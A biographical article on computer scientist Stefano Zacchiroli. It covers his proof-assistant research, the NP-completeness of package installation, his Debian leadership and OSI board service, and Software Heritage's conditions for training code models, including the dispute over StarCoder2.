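# Stefano Zacchiroli: his career in Debian, Software Heritage and research, and his part in the open source AI debate

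## Studies in Bologna and university posts in Paris

Stefano Zacchiroli is an Italian and French computer scientist and a full professor at Télécom Paris, an engineering school. His home page also lists three terms as leader of the Debian project, a past seat on the board of the Open Source Initiative, and co-founding Software Heritage, the largest public archive of software source code. His views on "open source AI" draw attention largely because of these roles. Debian and the Open Source Initiative each maintain criteria for what counts as free or open source, and both have had to consider how those criteria apply to AI models. Software Heritage holds the kind of source code that companies use to train models that write code. The dispute is over whether a developer may call an AI system open source while withholding its training data.

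### The terms of the dispute

Free software is software that anyone may run, study, change and share. These permissions are called the four freedoms, and "free" refers to them, not to the price. To study or change a program, people need its source code, the text that programmers write, because the form a computer runs is almost unreadable.

Open source software comes under a licence that meets the Open Source Definition, a list of conditions that the non-profit Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains. In practice, "free software" and "open source software" cover nearly the same programs. Debian, a volunteer project that dates from 1993, makes a complete free operating system. Software in the main part of its archive must meet the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG). The Open Source Definition began as an adaptation of the DFSG, so arguments about one tend to apply to the other.

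Some free software licences define source code as the preferred form of modification, meaning the version of a work that someone would choose in order to change it. This definition rarely causes trouble for ordinary software, but it is harder to apply to AI models. A model's output depends on its weights, often billions of numbers, which a computer sets by adjusting them automatically on training data such as text, images or code. Someone who wants a different model can adjust the weights further or build the model again from the training data. People disagree about whether the weights or the training data are the preferred form.

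### Bologna: helping people write proofs

Zacchiroli took both his degrees in computer science at the University of Bologna. Andrea Asperti supervised his thesis for the Laurea, then the standard Italian degree, in the academic year 2001–2002. *Web services per il supporto alla dimostrazione interattiva* ("Web services in support of interactive proof") describes a set of web programs for handling a library of formal mathematics. One of the programs fetched documents from the library's servers, and the chapter about it starts from the distribution model of APT, Debian's tool for installing software. Zacchiroli had become a Debian developer in 2001.

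He stayed in Asperti's research group for his doctorate, again with Asperti as supervisor, and defended his thesis on 16 April 2007. The thesis, *User interaction widgets for interactive theorem proving* (Zacchiroli, 2007), presents his share of the work on Matita ("pencil" in Italian), a proof assistant that the group had written from scratch over eight years. A mathematician writes a proof in a formal language, and Matita checks every step.

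The thesis is about making such a strict program easier to use. Mathematical notation is ambiguous: a plus sign can mean one operation on whole numbers and another on matrices. Many proof assistants made users specify which they meant, but Matita inferred it from the context. The thesis also deals with compound commands, which keep a proof script short but which the usual interfaces could only run all at once, so users couldn't see the steps inside. Zacchiroli's replacement, "tinycals", let them stop at each step. Another part covers a network of web services, called "tutors", that tried to finish open parts of a proof on their own and sent back hints.

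None of this research is about open source, though Zacchiroli says in the acknowledgements that he had already given free software "a huge share of my spare time in the last 9 years".

### Posts in Paris

By 2008 Zacchiroli was at the laboratory Preuves, Programmes et Systèmes ("proofs, programs and systems") at Université Paris Diderot, according to the address in *Solving Package Dependencies* (Treinen and Zacchiroli, 2008). The Org's career profile, *Stefano Zacchiroli*, lists two posts in the following years: researcher at IRILL and associate professor at Paris Diderot. Inria, the French national institute for computer science, set up IRILL as a research centre for free software in September 2010 with Paris Diderot and another Paris university, so his post there cannot have begun earlier. Its first director was Roberto Di Cosmo, with whom Zacchiroli later founded Software Heritage.

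In 2020 ICSE, a leading conference on software engineering, listed Zacchiroli as an associate professor at "Université de Paris", on leave at Inria. He was still at the same university, since Paris Diderot had merged with Paris Descartes under that name in 2019. It became Université Paris Cité in 2022, after he had left. The old names still appear in later sources. In *Free and Open Source Software and Academia*, Di Cosmo (2024) gives his affiliation as "Université de Paris Cité", and Télécom Paris' *European award for the Software Heritage initiative* (2026) places him at Paris-Diderot.

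According to The Org, Zacchiroli became a full professor at Télécom Paris, part of the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, in September 2021. His stated interests have also changed. His ICSE profile still listed formal methods, the mathematical checking of programs and proofs, first. His Télécom Paris profile omits them and lists digital commons, open source software engineering, computer security and the software supply chain. Recent news on his staff page includes prizes for papers on reproducible builds, a technique in which independent parties compile the same source code and compare the results bit for bit. A match is evidence that the program people download was built from the published source.

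### Why installing software is a hard search problem

Zacchiroli moved from work on proofs to work on open source through a problem that belongs to both. Debian ships software in packages, and each package lists the packages it depends on and those it conflicts with. An installer has to find a set in which every package's dependencies are included and no two packages conflict. Treinen and Zacchiroli call these conditions "abundance" and "peace".

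The difficulty appears with as few as three packages. Suppose a user wants to install an editor that needs version 1 of a dictionary and any version of a spelling checker. Version 1 of the checker works with dictionary 1, but version 2 needs dictionary 2, and the system can hold only one version of a package at a time. If the installer picks the newest checker, it must also install dictionary 2, which rules out the dictionary the editor needs. Checker 1 and dictionary 1 would work, but the installer can find that solution only by undoing its choice of checker, which seemed fine at the time.

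The same problem can be written as logic. Let $e$ stand for "the editor is on the system", $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the two checkers, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ for the two dictionaries. Then all of these must hold at once:

$$e, \quad e \to (s_1 \lor s_2), \quad e \to d_1, \quad s_1 \to d_1, \quad s_2 \to d_2, \quad \neg(s_1 \land s_2), \quad \neg(d_1 \land d_2)$$

Making $e$, $s_1$ and $d_1$ true and the other two false satisfies every condition. Deciding whether any such assignment exists is the satisfiability problem, SAT, one of the most studied problems in computer science. Any SAT problem can also be translated into a question about installing packages. Installation is therefore NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Thirty packages with two versions each allow more than a billion selections.

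Testing packages two at a time is not enough either. Treinen and Zacchiroli show this with a construction that works for any number of packages. For three, suppose there are packages $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, and helpers $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$, only one of which can be installed at a time. Each $a$ needs a helper with a different number from its own. Any two of the $a$'s can be installed together with the helper whose number matches neither. All three cannot, because every helper has the same number as one of them.

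The first proof of NP-completeness, from 2006, was not by Zacchiroli and covered dependencies as expressive as Debian's. In 2012 he, Pietro Abate, Di Cosmo and Ralf Treinen reported that much less is enough to make the problem NP-complete. According to *Dependency Solving Is Still Hard, but We Are Getting Better at It* (Abate, Di Cosmo and colleagues, 2020), it is already NP-complete if packages come in several versions and the system does not allow two versions of one package to be installed together, as in the editor example. Almost all package managers, the programs that install packages and keep track of them, meet both conditions.

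Real package collections can be much easier to check than the worst case. A tool from EDOS, a European project that ended in 2007, checked all 21,617 packages of one Debian release in about five seconds. A proper solver was therefore practical, but most installers of the time did not use one. When a user requested a package, Debian's apt-get would try the latest version, and it could fail even where an older version would have worked.

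EDOS's successor, Mancoosi, set out to fix this. It started in February 2008 with three years of European Union funding, and Zacchiroli worked on its dependency side. The project aimed for a fast solver that always finds a solution if there is one and picks the best by the user's own criteria, such as the smallest download. It defined a common format for upgrade problems, CUDF, rather than relying on a solver of its own. From 2010 to 2012 it ran a yearly competition in which solvers from different research groups worked on user-submitted and randomly generated problems. Package managers could then translate their problems into CUDF and pass them to whichever solver did best.

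About half of the proposal had caught on by 2020, when Abate and colleagues reviewed its adoption. Several major package managers had moved to proper solvers, but thirteen of the eighteen in the census still used one written ad hoc instead of sharing. Only opam, the package manager for the programming language OCaml, had adopted the whole design, while Debian's apt offered outside solvers as an option. Part of the problem was technical, because CUDF suited Debian-style version rules better than those of npm, the JavaScript package manager. The rest was social, as many communities would have had to rebuild a key tool around a standard over which each had little say. It probably helped in opam's case that some of the people behind the proposal belonged to the OCaml community.

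### Who writes public code

Zacchiroli's later research moved from packages to the people who write them. *Gender Differences in Public Code Contributions* (Zacchiroli, 2020) used the Software Heritage archive to track women's contributions over fifty years. *Worldwide Gender Differences in Public Code Contributions* (Rossi and Zacchiroli, 2022) broke these contributions down by region, using 2.2 billion commits (recorded changes to code) from 43 million authors. Women were 8.1% of the authors and had made 13.5% of the commits. Their share had grown for decades but fell in 2020. The pandemic is a plausible cause, but the timing alone does not prove it.

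Zacchiroli received a Google Award for Inclusion Research in 2022. Google Research's *Award for inclusion research program* describes unrestricted gifts of up to $60,000 to a professor's university for computing research that benefits historically marginalised groups. The 2022 round closed on 13 July, according to Özyeğin University's *Google* notice, so the work with Rossi came before the award. A follow-up on the pandemic, *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Women's Contribution to Public Code* (Casanueva, Rossi and colleagues, 2024), came after the award and examined the question of cause. The paper names no funder, so only its subject and timing link it to the award.

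The researchers started with 3.8 billion commits by 71 million authors. They used a program to guess each author's gender from first names, and took the country from email domains. They then applied difference in differences, a method from economics that compares changes rather than levels. Women in the sample already made fewer commits than men before the pandemic, so a gap during it would not by itself show that the pandemic had an effect. The researchers therefore tested whether the gap grew more in places and periods with strict distancing rules than in those with light ones. They adjusted for each person's usual level of activity, worldwide weekly fluctuations, and the long-run trend of each gender.

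Women in the sample averaged 0.380 commits a week and men 0.620, a gap of 0.240. The gap grew by 0.088 commits a week under the strictest rules and by 0.066, or around 28%, at three quarters of full strictness. In the analysis that used deaths instead of rules, each additional COVID-19 death per 100,000 inhabitants widened the gap by 2.1%.

The loss fell mostly on people who code in their free time. Casanueva and colleagues grouped contributors by when they had made their commits before 2020, counting 7 am to 7 pm on weekdays as working hours. Among those who had committed only outside these hours, the strictest rules reduced women's average output by 66% relative to men's. The reduction was 33% for those who had made most of their commits outside working hours and 19% for those who had made most of them within. There was no statistically significant effect for people who had committed only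 during working hours. Childcare is a plausible explanation, because school closures reduced spare time, and women took on more of the extra care, while paid work continued from home.

A second test, by email address, gives weaker support. It showed no significant effect for people with company addresses, but they were only 1.7% of the sample, and the estimate for them (a loss of 0.079 commits) is close to the one for everybody, with a very wide margin of error. That is too little data to show that professionals were spared. Gender guessing is a bigger weakness in the evidence, since the program could not classify 61.4% of commit authors active between May 2018 and May 2022, and some women hide their gender online to avoid harassment. However, these errors could produce the result by themselves only if they shifted along with the lockdowns, which the researchers think is unlikely. The main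 estimate also barely changes when they leave out the United States, where email addresses are a poor guide to location.

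## Debian project leader and Open Source Initiative director

Zacchiroli became a Debian developer (a full member of the project) in March 2001 because he wanted Debian to support OCaml properly. In *DPL platform* (Zacchiroli, 2010), the manifesto for his first successful campaign for Debian project leader (DPL), he recalls that he initially cared only about his own packages and ignored the community. That changed in 2004, when he met the community at LinuxTag, a free software fair in Germany, and became fascinated by it.

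He helped form the team that maintains Debian's OCaml packages, about 150 of them with "insanely intricate inter-dependencies". He also joined the quality assurance team, which deals with problems across the archive, and from 2006 co-maintained the Package Tracking System, which gathers information about each package. In September 2009 he began fixing one release-critical bug a day. These are faults serious enough to delay Debian's next release. Most packages have their own maintainer, so this meant changing other people's work. He continued until he became leader in April 2010, and other members carried it on.

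### What a project leader can do

The current version of Debian's constitution (Debian, 2022) gives the leader fairly few powers. The leader appoints delegates to run particular areas, makes urgent decisions and those for which nobody else is responsible, and decides how to spend the project's money in consultation with members. In 2010, for example, Zacchiroli appointed four people to the system administration team and one as auditor (*DPL delegations*, 2010).

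The limits on the leader's power are stricter than in most organisations. Members don't have to do any work, even if the leader assigns it. The leader can replace a delegate but can't reverse a decision the delegate has already made, and only delegates can admit or expel members. The members can overrule the leader through a general resolution, a vote of the whole membership. Zacchiroli served under an earlier version of Debian's constitution, from 2007, but the main restriction, that members can't be forced to work, was the same. In a 2012 message to Debian's election mailing list, he wrote that the leader has no power to "make" anyone work on something, and called this "a very good principle".

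Debian is a "do-ocracy", in which whoever does the work decides how to do it. In his 2010 platform, Zacchiroli argued that this works imperfectly in a project of Debian's size: dull tasks go undone, people hold on to posts they neglect, and access restrictions keep out others who could help. He saw it as the leader's duty to find volunteers for the dull tasks, reassign the neglected posts and challenge the restrictions.

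Debian project leaders serve one-year terms. In the Linux Today interview *How Debian has grown*, Zacchiroli said that a longer commitment would scare off most volunteers, and that a short term gives a leader who burns out an easy way to leave.

### The elections of 2010, 2011 and 2012

Zacchiroli first ran for Debian project leader in 2009 and lost to the incumbent, Steve McIntyre, as Linux Pro Magazine reported in *Steve McIntyre Re-Elected as Debian Project Leader*. McIntyre did not seek a third term in 2010, and Zacchiroli won against three other candidates.

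Debian's voters rank the candidates and an option called "None Of The Above". A candidate who beats every other option head to head wins. The table gives these results from the official pages, Debian (2010), Debian (2011) and Debian (2012), and the turnout from the project secretary's statistics, *Debian Project Leader Election 2012 Results* (Roeckx, 2012).

| Year | Members | Voters | Turnout | Votes for and against Zacchiroli in each pairing |
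|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 886 | 436 | 49.2% | Wouter Verhelst 300–102; Margarita Manterola 271–124; Charles Plessy 373–33 |
| 2011 | 911 | 392 | 43.0% | None Of The Above 385–5 |
| 2012 | 948 | 403 | 42.5% | Wouter Verhelst 347–37; Gergely Nagy 354–34 |

Turnout in 2010 was the highest since 2005, partly because the membership roll had shrunk from 1,013 to 886 in a year. The number of voters also rose, from 361 to 436, but 436 voters would have been only 43% of the old roll.

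In his 2010 platform, Zacchiroli promised monthly reports on the leader's work, easier ways into the project, money for face-to-face meetings, clearer accounts, and opinion polls to show when a loud minority was holding up a discussion. In 2011 he added a yearly survey of users and help for companies that work with Debian. By 2012 he was mainly asking for time to finish what he had started and to prepare possible successors. He was the first person to win three leadership elections in a row.

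### What came of the promises

He kept the promise about reports. He took daily notes, which members could read on a project machine, and sent out a monthly summary. When he didn't have time for both the leader's tasks and the reports, he dropped some of the tasks and kept reporting on the rest.

Debian had long treated packaging as the normal way to become a member, and Zacchiroli wanted the project to recognise translators, writers and designers too. During his first term, the members voted to welcome people who do not maintain packages. In his next manifesto, *DPL platform* (Zacchiroli, 2011), he wrote that such members had technically existed before, but that the vote encouraged more people to apply, and several already had.

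Debian's membership grew throughout his time in office. The quorum for a leadership election is $\tfrac{3}{2}\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of members, so the quorum of 47.15 for the following election (Debian, 2013) corresponds to 988 members, 102 more than in 2010. These figures are weak evidence that the new policy caused the growth, because they don't separate packagers from other members and the count starts just after a sharp drop.

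Ubuntu was the most popular of Debian's derivatives, the systems that other groups build from it. In 2010 Zacchiroli said that about 70% of the packages in Ubuntu's releases were unmodified Debian packages. He wanted Ubuntu to credit Debian and send its improvements back, but admitted that Debian could not force anyone to do so. He also thought Debian should set an example with the software it took from others.

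Debian later set up a front desk for derivatives and a census of them, and Zacchiroli represented Debian at several of the derivatives' meetings. In *DPL platform* (Zacchiroli, 2012), he wrote that Debian was doing well at attracting developers from derivatives. He gave no count of those developers or of the changes derivatives sent back, so there is better evidence that relations became more organised than that Debian gained much code.

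Making Debian's finances transparent was harder. Debian cannot hold property directly in most countries, so other organisations hold it instead. The oldest of them, the American non-profit Software in the Public Interest (SPI), had more than $60,000 of Debian's money in 2010. Zacchiroli had promised that members and contributors would be able to see what came in and went out. A year later there was an index of the organisations with pointers to their reports, but he conceded that Debian still had "a long way to go". One of his monthly reports, *deferred bits from the DPL for March 2012* (Zacchiroli, 2012), announced a one-year deadline for claiming expenses, because older claims made it hard to know how much the project could spend.

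By Zacchiroli's last day in office, in April 2013, members could consult a ledger of transactions from 2010 to 2013, with donors' names removed. The ledger still lacked many of the bank transactions at SPI, so Debian could not publish meaningful regular accounts. He had written the year before that asking for donations without publishing such reports was not acceptable, so by his own standard he had not kept this promise.

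Legal work took up a good deal of Zacchiroli's third term. The Software Freedom Law Center, which advised Debian without charge, checked Debian's procedure for answering requests to use its trademarks. It also helped with guidelines on how Debian could let users play DVDs and with a policy for handling copyright complaints. The policy removed one obstacle to making a package-sharing site an official Debian service.

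Zacchiroli did not carry out some of his plans and had only partly completed others by 2012. He never used the opinion polls because he found no need for them. The user survey had not begun, and the planned network of local groups was unfinished. A mailing list for companies existed, but he had not yet invited them to join.

### "Little more than an administrative job"

Verhelst, who stood against Zacchiroli twice, made the main criticism. In his 2010 *Platform for Wouter Verhelst*, he only doubted that such ambitious goals would be easy to meet. In his 2012 platform, he praised Zacchiroli for being open about his work while keeping confidential matters private, but complained that under him the post had become "little more than an administrative job". Verhelst thought a leader's real power was that members listened, and that a leader should use it to propose a direction. He argued that some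 of Zacchiroli's plans had already failed to work out in two terms, so a third would mean a standstill.

Zacchiroli disagreed that he had avoided change, and pointed out that each of his platforms had opened with a vision for Debian. He had also given dozens of talks on why the project mattered, citing its independence from any company and its refusal to offer non-free software by default. He thought Verhelst's vision of Debian as a welcoming place to work was not enough, since almost every free software project wants that.

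On Debian's election mailing list in 2012, he also answered the charge of bureaucracy and accepted the word. He asked for a written description of each delegate's tasks so that members could look up who was responsible for what, which had helped settle conflicts. He also asked teams to announce their working meetings before he approved the cost, and to publish a report before they claimed expenses. This showed sponsors what their money paid for and removed the suspicion of "cabals meeting in secret on Debian money".

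That seems a good defence of the procedures, but it doesn't fully answer Verhelst, who wanted more leadership as well as less administration. The vote doesn't settle the matter either, because the count shows which candidate a member preferred but not by how much, and members also preferred Verhelst to "None Of The Above" by 310 to 60. Still, in *DPL vote, 2012* (Verhelst, 2012), Verhelst called the result "trashing the opposition" and concluded that most of the project probably saw the leader's job differently, but stood by the criticism.

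### Why he did not stand in 2013

Zacchiroli had announced during the 2012 campaign that a third term would be his last. He said he had other long-term plans within Debian, but he also worried about how the project would replace him. He had started with almost no idea what the job involved, and thought future candidates should be able to try it first. Earlier calls for helpers had brought three replies, and nothing came of them. One explanation he offered was that people don't step in when somebody else seems to have things in hand, which a fixed departure date might change.

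After the election, Debian quoted him as promising to "make myself replaceable". The second attempt to find helpers got further than the first, and a group of them held public online meetings during his last year. Three candidates stood in 2013, up from one in 2011. Lucas Nussbaum, who had questioned Zacchiroli closely about the helpers plan a year earlier, beat Moray Allan by 210 votes to 141 and Nagy by 279 to 62. In a blog post from that campaign, *So you want to be a leader* (2013), one member called Zacchiroli's time in office long and "very successful".

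### The OSI board, 2014 to 2017

As leader, Zacchiroli had proposed that Debian become one of the first affiliates of OSI. Affiliates are non-profit organisations connected with open source that choose some of OSI's directors, and in 2014 he stood for one of those seats. In his candidate statement, *Stefano Zacchiroli 2014* (Zacchiroli, 2014), he described OSI, Debian and the Free Software Foundation (FSF), which campaigns for the four freedoms, as the "gatekeepers of the core values of our movement". He argued that the Open Source Definition was becoming dated and had diverged from the DFSG "for no particularly good reason". He wanted to realign the two and have OSI work more closely with the FSF.

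The affiliates selected him for a three-year term, as OSI's president announced in *OSI Board Changes 2014* (Phipps, 2014). According to the Open Source Initiative's *OSI Board of Directors*, the board is the organisation's highest authority. It approves the budget, sets strategy and formally appoints its own directors, with the members' votes as advice.

The Open Source Initiative also rules on licences. Its *OSI Board Meeting Minutes, February 4th, 2015* (2015) record that directors voted to approve the Universal Permissive License, which the software company Oracle had discussed with them. They had first clarified some of its wording and agreed that it met the Open Source Definition. The *January 13th 2016 Board Meeting Minutes* (2016) record the approval of three licences from Quebec. Other directors proposed both motions, so the votes show what the board did while Zacchiroli was a director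 more than what he pressed for.

The board discussed cooperation with the FSF, one of his stated aims. The Open Source Initiative's *OSI Board Meeting Minutes, Wednesday April 30th, 2014* (2014) record that, at a meeting he attended, directors discussed a joint campaign with the FSF and the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, to encourage people to keep their copyrights. The three organisations' relationship was on the agenda again at a meeting he attended in October 2015, but the board was still asking what OSI wanted from such a coalition, according to the Open Source Initiative's *October 14, 2015 Board Meeting Minutes* (2015). His other aim was not achieved, and the Open Source Definition and the DFSG remain separate texts.

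The Open Source Initiative's *March 29, 2017 Board Meeting Minutes* (2017) still list him as a director, though absent, and he left the board when his term ended that spring. OSI began work on a definition of open source AI in 2022, so he had no part in it as a director.

In July 2015, while he was on the board, Zacchiroli received an O'Reilly Open Source Award at OSCON, technology publisher O'Reilly Media's open source conference. The award honours individuals for their leadership and contributions to open source.

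## Co-founding Software Heritage and deciding who may train AI on it

In 2014, the year he joined OSI's board, Zacchiroli and Roberto Di Cosmo set out to archive all public source code. Di Cosmo recalls in Software Heritage's *Activity Report 2025* (2025) that people were already working to preserve the web but had overlooked code. A team of two quietly built the first infrastructure in 2015 at Inria, which launched the project on 30 June 2016. UNESCO became a partner in April 2017, and the archive opened to the public in June 2018.

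Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli (2017) explained in *Software Heritage* why they thought this was urgent. Code was scattered across hosting sites, package collections and developers' own web pages, and projects often moved between them. The hosting sites did not guarantee long-term preservation. Two popular ones, Gitorious and Google Code, announced in 2015 that they would close, and more than 1.5 million projects had to move. Researchers also had no single collection in which to study public code as a whole. The founders compared this to doing astronomy without a very large telescope.

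They decided to archive everything rather than select, because nobody can tell early on which projects will matter. Their example was PHP, which began in 1995 as a set of tools for personal home pages and became the most popular language for web programming. They also chose to keep each project's full development history, but leave its website and mailing lists to other archives.

Di Cosmo became director and Zacchiroli became chief technology officer. Zacchiroli told Software Heritage (2025) that he took the post because the team was small and he had done technical work on free software for decades. On 3 July 2024, Software Heritage (2024) announced that he would become chief scientific officer and keep some of his old duties until it found a successor. Zacchiroli said the new title matched his work, since he had mainly been doing research for years. Thomas Aynaud had taken over as chief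 technology officer by April 2025.

### How the archive works

Programs called listers list the projects on each hosting site or in each package collection. A scheduler selects which to visit, and programs called loaders fetch the code and its history. Sites record history in different formats, so the loaders convert everything to a common one. They also compute a hash for each item, a short string of characters that depends only on the item's content. If the archive already has an item with that hash, the loader doesn't store it again.

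The hashes build on one another. Let $H$ be the hash function, which for Software Heritage is the one that Git, the most widely used tool for tracking changes to code, applies to its own files. Leaving out some bookkeeping details:

$$h_{\text{file}} = H(\text{bytes})$$

$$h_{\text{directory}} = H(\text{name}_1, h_1, \dots, \text{name}_k, h_k)$$

$$h_{\text{commit}} = H(h_{\text{directory}}, h_{\text{earlier commits}}, \text{author, date, message})$$

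A directory's hash depends on the names and hashes of everything in it, and a commit's hash depends on the project's main directory and on the commits before it. Changing one character of a file therefore changes the hash of every directory above it and of every commit that builds on that version. This structure, called a Merkle graph, makes tampering visible and saves a great deal of space.

*Software Heritage Identifiers* (Nesbitt, 2026) gives the example of a file that appears in both an npm package and a Debian package. Suppose the npm loader finds the file first. It hashes the file's bytes, finds no match in the archive and stores the file. When the Debian loader later unpacks its package, it computes the same hash and does not store the file again. If the two packages differ elsewhere, the archive adds a second directory that points to the same stored copy. The archive can then list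 every place where the file has appeared. A renamed copy would also match, because the directory records the name. But if Debian's maintainer had corrected a single comma in the file, the archive would keep both versions.

A SWHID is such a hash with a label in front. For dates.js it would be "swh:1:cnt:" followed by 40 characters, where 1 is the scheme's version and "cnt" stands for content. The other types are "dir" for a directory, "rev" for a commit, "rel" for a release and "snp" for a snapshot of a whole repository. Anyone with a copy of the item can compute its SWHID and check that it matches, without asking Software Heritage or any other authority. A web address can't be checked this way, and it stops working if the site closes. The scheme became an international standard, ISO/IEC 18670, on 23 April 2025.

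One weakness is the old hash function, SHA-1. Researchers have constructed different files that share a SHA-1 hash. Software Heritage listed the ability to take in repositories with such conflicts among its improvements for 2025.

### Size and governance

In early 2017 the archive held about 3 billion distinct files from 50 million projects. By October 2026, according to Nesbitt, it held about 30 billion files, 23 billion directories and 6 billion commits from 445 million origins, the places from which it collects code. For 2025, Di Cosmo's letter in the activity report gives 56 billion files, but the statistics page gives 27 billion. The figure of 27 billion fits the later count much better, and 56 billion is close to the total for files, directories and commits.

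The archive is less complete for recent code than for old code. In September 2026, Nesbitt checked the source repositories of about 9,800 heavily used packages and found that the archive had the latest commit for 71.3% of them. It had an older snapshot for 95.1% of the rest. The crawler has too many origins to revisit them all often.

The founders wanted a non-profit foundation with backing from several sectors, because they didn't trust any one company to last long enough. Software Heritage is non-profit and has 25 sponsors, but the Inria Foundation still hosts it. An advisory board set up in 2025 is looking for a legal structure and a source of income that would make it independent. The advisory board includes Simon Phipps, who was OSI's president when Zacchiroli joined OSI's board.

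Partner institutions run full copies of the archive, called mirrors, in Italy and Greece. Software Heritage's *Takeaways* (2026) announced another in Spain, to be followed by one in Germany.

### Research on the whole collection

In 2020, Zacchiroli, Guillaume Rousseau and Di Cosmo published a study of how fast public code grows. They found that the number of new files per year had doubled about every 22 months for more than two decades, and new commits about every 30 months. In a 2025 talk at Télécom Paris, *Free/Open Source Software in the Era of AI Hype*, Zacchiroli gave somewhat slower rates from a fitted curve, with doubling times of 2.05 years for files and 2.87 years for commits. Files grow faster than commits in both sets of figures, so the average commit adds more new files than it used to. The true growth may be slower than both estimates, since old code is more likely to have disappeared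 before anyone could archive it.

At this size, even following the links between items is difficult. In 2020 Zacchiroli, Paolo Boldi, Antoine Pietri and Sebastiano Vigna adapted a compression method from research on social networks. By December 2024 it fitted the graph's 50 billion items and 700 billion links into 300 GiB of memory, according to Di Cosmo (2024), in *From Software Heritage to Code Commons*. That is remarkably compact:

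$$\frac{300 \times 2^{30} \times 8 \text{ bits}}{700 \times 10^{9} \text{ links}} \approx 3.7 \text{ bits per link}$$

Writing down which of 50 billion items a link points to would take 36 bits. The method uses fewer because related items tend to have similar links, so it can record mostly the differences. A single large server can hold the result and follow a link in tens of nanoseconds. Commit messages and other details don't fit, so looking those up is slower.

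The archive also visits projects repeatedly, which lets researchers see what has changed between visits. Zacchiroli explained in IP Paris' *When the code changes* (2025) that developers normally add to a project's history and rarely delete from it. But he and three colleagues found 8.7 million cases of rewritten or deleted history in 1.2 million repositories. Some were harmless automatic fixes, while in others people had removed passwords or similar secrets, or changed the licence retroactively.

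### The 2023 conditions for language models

The founders had not planned the archive for AI. Di Cosmo told Gent (2025), in *Initiative Aims to Enable Ethical Coding LLMs*, that after ChatGPT's success they realised they had the world's largest dataset for training models on code. Developers of language models, the systems that generate text or code, were also asking to use it.

On 19 October 2023, Software Heritage (2023) published its answer. It argued that companies were building these models whatever the archive did, so what mattered was how they built them and who benefited. It then set conditions for collaboration:

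1. The developer must release the model under "a suitable open license", with the documentation and tools needed to use it. The reason is that the model draws its knowledge from a commons, and no company should monopolise that knowledge.
2. The developer must identify the training data taken from the archive exactly, for example by publishing a list of SWHIDs. People can then study biases in the data, check whether it includes a particular piece of code, and credit authors when the model's output resembles their work.
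3. Where possible, authors must have a way to exclude their code before training begins. Software Heritage gave no separate reason for this one, but it had said that developers should build models in a "transparent and respectful way".

The second condition requires a list of SWHIDs rather than a copy of the files because the archive is already public. In his 2025 talk, Zacchiroli said that this made "identifiability" the next big requirement for reusing and modifying a model. Anyone with the list can fetch the same files and check each one.

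The conditions determine whom Software Heritage will work with, but they are a weaker restriction on AI companies in general. Software Heritage also offers the file contents and the graph through Amazon's open data programme, so a company that did not want its help could probably use the code without accepting the conditions.

### StarCoder2 and what Zacchiroli thought was missing

The first model to come out of such a collaboration was StarCoder2, released on 28 February 2024. It came from BigCode, a research project in which Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, worked with the software company ServiceNow and the chipmaker NVIDIA. It was trained mainly on The Stack v2, a dataset that BigCode built from the archive.

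BigCode used only the repositories that Software Heritage had collected from GitHub. After filtering by licence, it had 67.5 terabytes of code, and removing near-duplicates left 32.1. Choosing languages and cleaning the files reduced this to 2.4 terabytes, or 775 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Discussions from GitHub and other sources added another 140 billion. BigCode also published the programs it used to prepare the data.

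In *Pioneering the Future of Code Preservation and AI with StarCoder2* (2024), Software Heritage called the model "fully aligned" with the conditions. In March 2025, however, Zacchiroli described the results as "still not completely satisfying" and named two shortcomings.

The first was the model's licence, one of a family called RAIL. These licences let people use and share a model but prohibit certain uses, such as spreading false information to harm others. Free software must be available for any purpose, so neither Debian nor OSI would consider such a model free. Zacchiroli noted that RAIL was the usual choice for "open" models at the time and that ordinary permissive licences had since become more common. The first condition made the disagreement possible because it never defined a "suitable" licence.

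His other complaint was that The Stack v2 included public code with no explicit licence. BigCode had been stricter with the original StarCoder, training it on 6.4 terabytes of permissively licensed code selected from 102 terabytes, according to The Turing Way, a guide to research practice. Publishing code does not by itself give others permission to copy it, though the law may allow some copying for training. The 2023 conditions did not require training code to have a licence, so BigCode could meet them and still use code without one.

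### Objections from developers

Some developers objected much more strongly. In March 2024, Eure wrote to the mailing list of Guix, a free package manager, that BigCode was breaking the archive's own conditions (*Concerns/questions around Software Heritage Archive*, 2024). He complained about the unlicensed files, and he had tried a demonstration of a related model that produced code without naming its source or licence. He also said that opting out didn't work because many requests had waited nearly a year, BigCode had honoured only one, and authors had to use GitHub, which is not free software.

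Using unlicensed files doesn't breach the second condition, which requires developers to identify the data, not to have a licence for it. The demonstration is a better objection, because one stated reason for identifying the data was to credit authors, and a list of billions of files doesn't show which of them influenced a given answer. Di Cosmo has conceded that tracing this influence is harder than checking licences.

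The opt-out complaint seems the most serious, because the third condition asks for exclusion before training. In a report titled arborelia, in *Legal issue(s)*, another developer said that BigCode had removed their code from a newer version of the dataset but had trained StarCoder2 on the older one. Removing a file from a dataset does not change a model already trained on it. Di Cosmo told Gent that BigCode took opt-out requests through GitHub because this made it easier to check that they came from the real author.

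In June, Eure added that he had found his own code in the dataset under the GPL, a licence that requires modified versions to stay free when people distribute them. In *Next Steps For the Software Heritage Problem* (2024), Ludovic Courtès, a co-founder of Guix, disputed that the problem was general. He had searched for two well-known GPL programs and found neither. He pointed out that Eure's repositories had no separate licence file, only notices at the top of each source file, which a program might miss. If that is what happened, it makes Zacchiroli's second shortcoming more serious, because the new rule could admit code with an unrecognised licence as "unlicensed", while the old rule kept it out.

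Courtès thought the critics were blaming the wrong people. He argued that Software Heritage existed to share code, and that Hugging Face could have taken it without asking anyone, as other AI companies did. Software Heritage's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives worried authors a similar answer. It says that companies may already have used any public code without consent, that the archive offers an "ethical alternative", and that the only sure protection is to make a repository private. This is probably accurate, but it doesn't help people who want to publish code for humans and keep it out of models much. Even if an author never submits a project, someone else can ask the archive to save it.

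Zacchiroli defended the general approach in an online exchange with see shy jo, the account of a free software developer who considered the third condition a "figleaf". He said he had contributed to the conditions but was not the one who decided on them. He argued that code models already exist, and that free software developers need free ones so that companies with proprietary tools don't gain an advantage. The developer replied that he was assuming that the models were useful, that they were necessary, and that their output would be free software. Zacchiroli admitted that the evidence on the first two points was inconclusive.

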